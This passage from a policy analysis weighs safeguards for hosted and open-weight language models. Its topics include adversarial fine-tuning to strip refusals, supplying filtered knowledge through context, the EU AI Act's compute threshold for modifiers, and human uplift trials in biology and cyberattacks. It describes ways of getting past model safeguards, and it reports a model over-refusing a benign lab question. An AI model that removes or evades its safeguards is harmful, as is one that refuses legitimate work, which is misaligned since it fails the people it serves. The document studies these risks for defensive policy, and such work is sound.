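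Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain from fine-tuning in biology to the model no longer refusing requests and to web browsing. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have helped mainly by letting the model use what it already knew or could look up. In cybersecurity, the original model already complied with the test requests and browsing rarely helped, so neither change made much difference.

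In this study, OpenAI may have underestimated the risk because the training data was fairly small, the agents' tools were simple, and the researchers didn't add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. But they also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models the same way, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. OpenAI designed the tests and made the release decision itself, although SecureBio ran some of the evaluations.

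Comparing a new model only with those already available could also lead developers to approve a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, and end up with very dangerous open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. The results are also of limited use for judging current models. OpenAI plans to remove o3, the study's main standard of comparison, from its developer service on December 11, 2026.

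### Making such tests routine

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the principle that developers of open-weight models should test a reasonable range of modifications that a malicious user could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. OpenAI applied this principle by evaluating modified versions of the models under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

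In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. Moonshot later reported hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but only for the model as released.

There is also no standard way to run these tests. Some researchers measure the resources an attack needs in tokens, and others in training steps, computation or human effort, which makes results hard to compare. Researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, although users can also weaken safeguards by merging models, removing some of the weights or storing the weights less precisely. A test that finds no danger may have used the wrong settings, so a developer needs to try many settings before drawing a conclusion.

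### The EU rule on modifiers

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider. The European Commission (2025) gave its interpretation in July 2025, in the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

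Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks that the most capable models pose. The guidelines use the amount of training computation as an indication that a change is significant.

| Situation | The modifier becomes a provider if training uses more than |
|---|---|
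| The modifier knows or can estimate the original training computation | One third of that amount |
| The amount is unknown and the model has systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| The amount is unknown and the model has no systemic risk | One third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²² |

A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document the change, summarize the new training data and have a copyright policy for it. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model and reduce its risks.

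If a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's service, it may be unclear which of them made the modification. The guidelines leave this to case-by-case judgment but say that control over the weights may be an important factor.

The Commission expected few modifications to meet the criterion at first and designed it mainly for the future. The guidelines describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Amendments to the Act took effect in July 2026, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions no change to the rule on modifiers.

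The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office first formally requested information from model providers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

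### What a compute threshold leaves out

The amount of computation shows how much training someone has done, but not what the training taught the model. With N for the number of weights, D for the number of training tokens and six operations per weight per token, the one-third criterion for full fine-tuning becomes

6 · N · D(new) > ⅓ · 6 · N · D(original), or D(new) > D(original) / 3

The number of weights cancels out. For a model trained on 20 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to process more than 6.7 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Training an adapter takes somewhat less computation per token, so a modifier could train one on more data without crossing it.

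Training real adapters takes far less computation than this limit. Shemla and colleagues took 56 minutes on one processor to train theirs to use 23 industrial tools. Even at 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, roughly a ten-thousandth of the lowest threshold in the table. Removing a model's refusals can take similarly little computation. The threshold also rises with the computation used to train the original model, so people can make the largest modifications to the most heavily trained models without taking on new duties.

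In principle, an adapter trained with little computation could still count as a significant change if it greatly increased a model's capabilities or systemic risk. The certification company DEKRA reads the rules this way, treating both the change in capabilities and the computation as relevant. But according to the European Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically when they use more than a third of the original computation. It is therefore uncertain whether a dangerous adapter would count if training it took little computation.

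The rule doesn't cover skill files, because loading one involves no training. DEKRA also says that writing prompts or adding a few examples generally doesn't count as a substantial modification. Yet the SkillsBench results showed that a change in context can affect what an agent can do as much as many fine-tuning runs do. Other parts of the AI Act cover complete systems used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and could apply to an agent with skill files. Those rules depend on the system's purpose, regardless of how it gained the skill.

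A lower threshold would cover more adapters, but it would also impose paperwork on thousands of harmless projects and do little about deliberate misuse. The definition of a provider covers people who put a model on the EU market, which usually excludes someone who modifies a model for private use. A person planning a crime is also unlikely to file the required documents.

### The case for open modification

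Being able to modify a model freely has benefits that a hosted service can't fully provide. Much of the evidence on how fine-tuning works depends on this freedom. Dai and colleagues had to read and change a model's internal states to test where it stores new facts, and outside researchers could expose weak safeguards only because they could train the models themselves. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best then available. They also argue that open-weight models help keep control of AI from concentrating in a few companies.

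Privacy is another reason. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on patient records may be unable to send them to an outside company. It can instead fine-tune an open-weight model on its own computers. It can also keep using the fine-tuned model after the developer retires the base model.

Local control also makes it easier to adapt a model to a regional language, a specialized trade or a country's legal system, even when the market is too small to interest the original developer. Most such adaptations are harmless, so a safeguard that prevented all further training would block far more legitimate work than misuse. Some safeguards, such as TAR, also lower the model's general ability for every user.

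The AI Act recognizes some of these benefits by exempting providers of free and open-source models from certain documentation duties, unless a model has systemic risk. To qualify, a provider has to let people modify and redistribute the model. The provider may still verify users before they download the model, as long as this doesn't unfairly discriminate, and the license may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. These conditions can discourage careless misuse, but they can't stop anyone who already has the weights from misusing the model.

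## Which safeguard the evidence favors, case by case

An argument for putting a safeguard on one route, context or fine-tuning, needs five premises:

1. A harmful task requires certain information and the skill to use it.
2. Context supplies the information cheaply.
3. Context supplies missing skill only in part.
4. The person who wants to do harm can reach one route more easily than the other.
5. A safeguard on that route burdens this person more than it burdens legitimate users.

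If all five hold, the developer should start with the most accessible route that supplies what the person lacks. This is usually the context when information is missing, but it may be fine-tuning when the model lacks a skill.

The missing skill can be the model's, such as planning an experiment, or the person's, such as carrying one out. The experiments on fine-tuning and context measure only the model's skill, so the argument also needs evidence about people.

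### Trials with people

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. Four trials have since tested whether models help people do such work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and a random half also had the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees worked on the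 three-day task of making bacteria produce a protein. Half had only the internet, and the others also had ChatGPT o1.

The other two trials took place entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) had 157 people attempt simulated cyberattacks, half of them without AI.

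| Trial | People | Result with a model, compared with no model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, eight weeks | 153 | 5.2% completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Laboratory, three days | 10 | 3 of 5 succeeded on the first attempt, against 1 of 5 |
| Biology at a computer | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Simulated cyberattacks | 157 | Mostly no significant difference in completed attacks |

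The models helped most when the task was to produce an answer. Even on those tasks, most answers were probably wrong, since the commentary *Novice Uplift?* puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. Novices with models beat experts on three of four tests, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help.

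The laboratory results are less certain. Experts and professional forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). In the Los Alamos pilot, a split at least as favorable to the model as the one observed would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

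The cyberattack trial found little benefit even though it required no manual skill. Novices gained 18 percentage points on the easiest attack, with the largest gains on its opening questions, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. Models may therefore help people more with answering questions than with completing a long series of steps, whether or not those steps are manual.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

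A later analysis of the largest laboratory trial suggests that information was part of the problem there too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used notebooks and conversations from the trial to find out where participants had failed at molecular cloning, the assembly of pieces of DNA. Participants first had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

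Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right materials, but many also requested and used wrong ones. Only 29 used the right materials and the right method, and 12 of these succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) it would have been if all 56 had started with a workable plan.

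If all 60 people had used a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, about 25 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so better advice wouldn't have removed the whole barrier.

None of the four trials compared a fine-tuned model with one that had documents in its context, or a filtered model with an unfiltered one. The trials help show what people lack, but they don't directly test which safeguard would stop those people.

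### Objections to the premises

Skill may be less of a barrier than the argument assumes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in weeks without supervision, whereas diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years of experience. But more than 90% of both groups in the eight-week trial failed to complete the core tasks, so people who learn individual techniques quickly can't necessarily combine them soon afterward.

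The objection is stronger for people who already have laboratory training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that experts in neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts may lack only information, which makes knowledge-access safeguards more important. The two laboratory trials tested only novices.

Automation could also reduce the need for human skill. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own. If machines do the work, a person's inexperience offers less protection, but someone still has to control access to the machines.

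Information isn't always easy to supply, either. A user has to find the right document and recognize it as right, and many people in the cloning task didn't notice that their plan was wrong. The premise therefore holds for public facts that are easy to check and is weaker for rare ones. Keeping details secret may not work forever, though. The UK's AI Security Institute is testing whether coding agents can rebuild specialized biology software from limited public information, and warns in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) that success could undermine restrictions on access to such tools.

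Most of the evidence that context supplies only part of a skill comes from older models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025. But *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra passed only 27% of its tests of developing a complete laboratory protocol, and still failed 14 of the 50 when given ten attempts at each. The model could simulate many individual operations but didn't reliably combine them into a workable plan. It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge. The gap between what context supplies and the full skill therefore seems to have narrowed but not closed.

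Someone turned away by a hosted service can also download an open-weight model instead. O'Brien and colleagues estimated in 2025 that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best hosted models. Safeguards on hosted models can still prevent misuse of the strongest models during that time, but they become less useful as the gap shrinks.

A model's refusal may already add little protection for some questions. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) tested several models on a technique for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Claude Opus 5's at 75%.

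That refusal also shows that a safeguard can burden legitimate users more than the people it is meant to stop. One question can't establish how often this happens, but the trials suggest refusals can achieve little. In the computer-based biology trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In the cyberattack trial, half of the people with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. These results favor narrower restrictions and access for verified researchers over refusing whole subjects.

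### Four kinds of material

A cooling machine can stand in for a harmful task without giving anyone dangerous information. Suppose a developer wanted to keep people from learning to repair one. They might need four things:

- a searchable fact, such as the boiling point of a common refrigerant
- a rare fact, such as a pressure limit recorded only in the manufacturer's internal manual
- a written procedure for tracing a fault through the machine
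- a skill learned only by practice, such as hearing that a compressor is about to fail

Neither kind of safeguard does much to keep a searchable fact from people, whether the model is hosted or open-weight. A person can look the fact up without the model, or paste the page into a filtered model's context. The restriction mainly inconveniences people with ordinary questions.

A rare fact is worth protecting because a person seeking it may have no other source. If the model never learned the fact, limits on fine-tuning don't protect it, because anyone who can train the model on the fact already has a text that states it and could put that text in the context. Fine-tuning matters if the model knows the fact but refuses to reveal it, because training can remove the refusal. Filtering the fact out of the original training data avoids that problem. A hosted service can then keep the material in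 a library for vetted users. An open-weight developer can only filter before release and hope that the document stays hard to find.

A user who has a written procedure needs a model that can follow it. SkillsBench shows that putting expert skill files in the context can help a model a lot without any training. A hosted service should therefore screen requests, uploaded instructions and responses first, and test fine-tuned versions as a further precaution. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this after release, so it should test the model beforehand with refusals removed, tools available and expert instructions in the context, and keep the weights private if the result is too dangerous. OpenAI's worst-case study is the nearest existing example of such a test.

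The case for restricting modification is strongest for skills that take practice. As with spotting forged signatures, written advice may not be enough, but thousands of labelled recordings could train a model to hear the difference. The small effect of Moonshot's filter on hacking suggests that filtering is a weaker substitute for these restrictions here than it is with facts. A hosted service can vet the recordings and the customer, then test the trained model. Once the weights are public, anyone with the recordings can do the training, so the main decision is again whether to release the weights.

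If the person has to do the listening, a safeguard on the model may not affect the skill. Controls on materials and equipment would then be more useful.

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. In the table below, "measured" means researchers tested the safeguard, or its failure, on similar material. "Inferred" means the choice of safeguard follows from related experiments or from the argument above.

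| Material | Model | Safeguard the evidence favors | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable fact | Hosted | No special restriction | Inferred |
| Searchable fact | Open-weight | No special restriction | Measured that context restores filtered facts; inferred that people can find them |
| Rare fact | Hosted | Filtering, with a library for vetted users | Measured for filtering; inferred for the library |
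| Rare fact | Open-weight | Filtering before release | Measured in small models, using harmless stand-ins |
| Written procedure | Hosted | Screening of requests, uploads and responses | Inferred from gains on ordinary tasks |
| Written procedure | Open-weight | Worst-case tests before deciding on release | Measured in part by OpenAI; inferred for expert instructions |
| Practiced skill | Hosted | Vetting of fine-tuning and tests of the trained model | Inferred |
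| Practiced skill | Open-weight | Training attacks before deciding on release | Measured that built-in resistance to removing refusals fails; inferred for new skills |

The results are least certain for procedures and practiced skills on hosted models. No study has compared what people can do with a model trained in a dangerous skill, or a harmless stand-in for it, and with one given the same skill in context. If context worked nearly as well for practiced skills, restricting fine-tuning would lose much of its advantage.

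### If models keep improving at using context

Critics can argue that restrictions on modifying models become less useful each year. The best score on CL-bench rose in early 2026, and Xu and colleagues' theorem implies that a frozen model needs fewer stored examples as it gets better at handling new cases. Someone who can't fine-tune a model might eventually get the same result by putting a good manual in its context.

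As a hypothetical example, suppose a person has a 50% chance of succeeding through fine-tuning and a 20% chance through context, and chooses the better route. Restrictions that lower the fine-tuning chance to 10% reduce the person's overall chance from 50% to 20%. If better models raise the context chance to 50%, the overall chance is 50% with or without the restrictions.

Developers can layer several safeguards instead of choosing one, which works when a person has to get past all of them. If a filter and a screening system each stop half of all attempts, and their failures are unrelated, only a quarter get through. Filtering can also make screening easier, because a user who has to supply the document that was filtered out may reveal what they are trying to do.

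But restrictions on context and fine-tuning often protect separate routes, so someone trying to misuse the model needs to get past only one. Adding safeguards to the harder route then does little, and every safeguard can block some legitimate work. O'Brien and colleagues found no combination of safeguards that withstood both fine-tuning and relevant text in the context, so combining safeguards is much less reliable for open-weight models.

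The better reason to keep restricting how customers modify hosted models is that fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards on material provided in context. A customer who trains away a model's refusals can then give it a document that it would previously have refused to use. This becomes more dangerous as in-context learning improves, because the same document helps the model more. Better in-context learning therefore strengthens the case for checking whether a fine-tuned model still refuses dangerous requests, though it weakens the case for restricting training that adds knowledge.

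Trials with people take so long that it is hard to measure how quickly the balance is changing. The eight-week laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, after developers had released stronger models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* proposes running such trials every six months and advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them.
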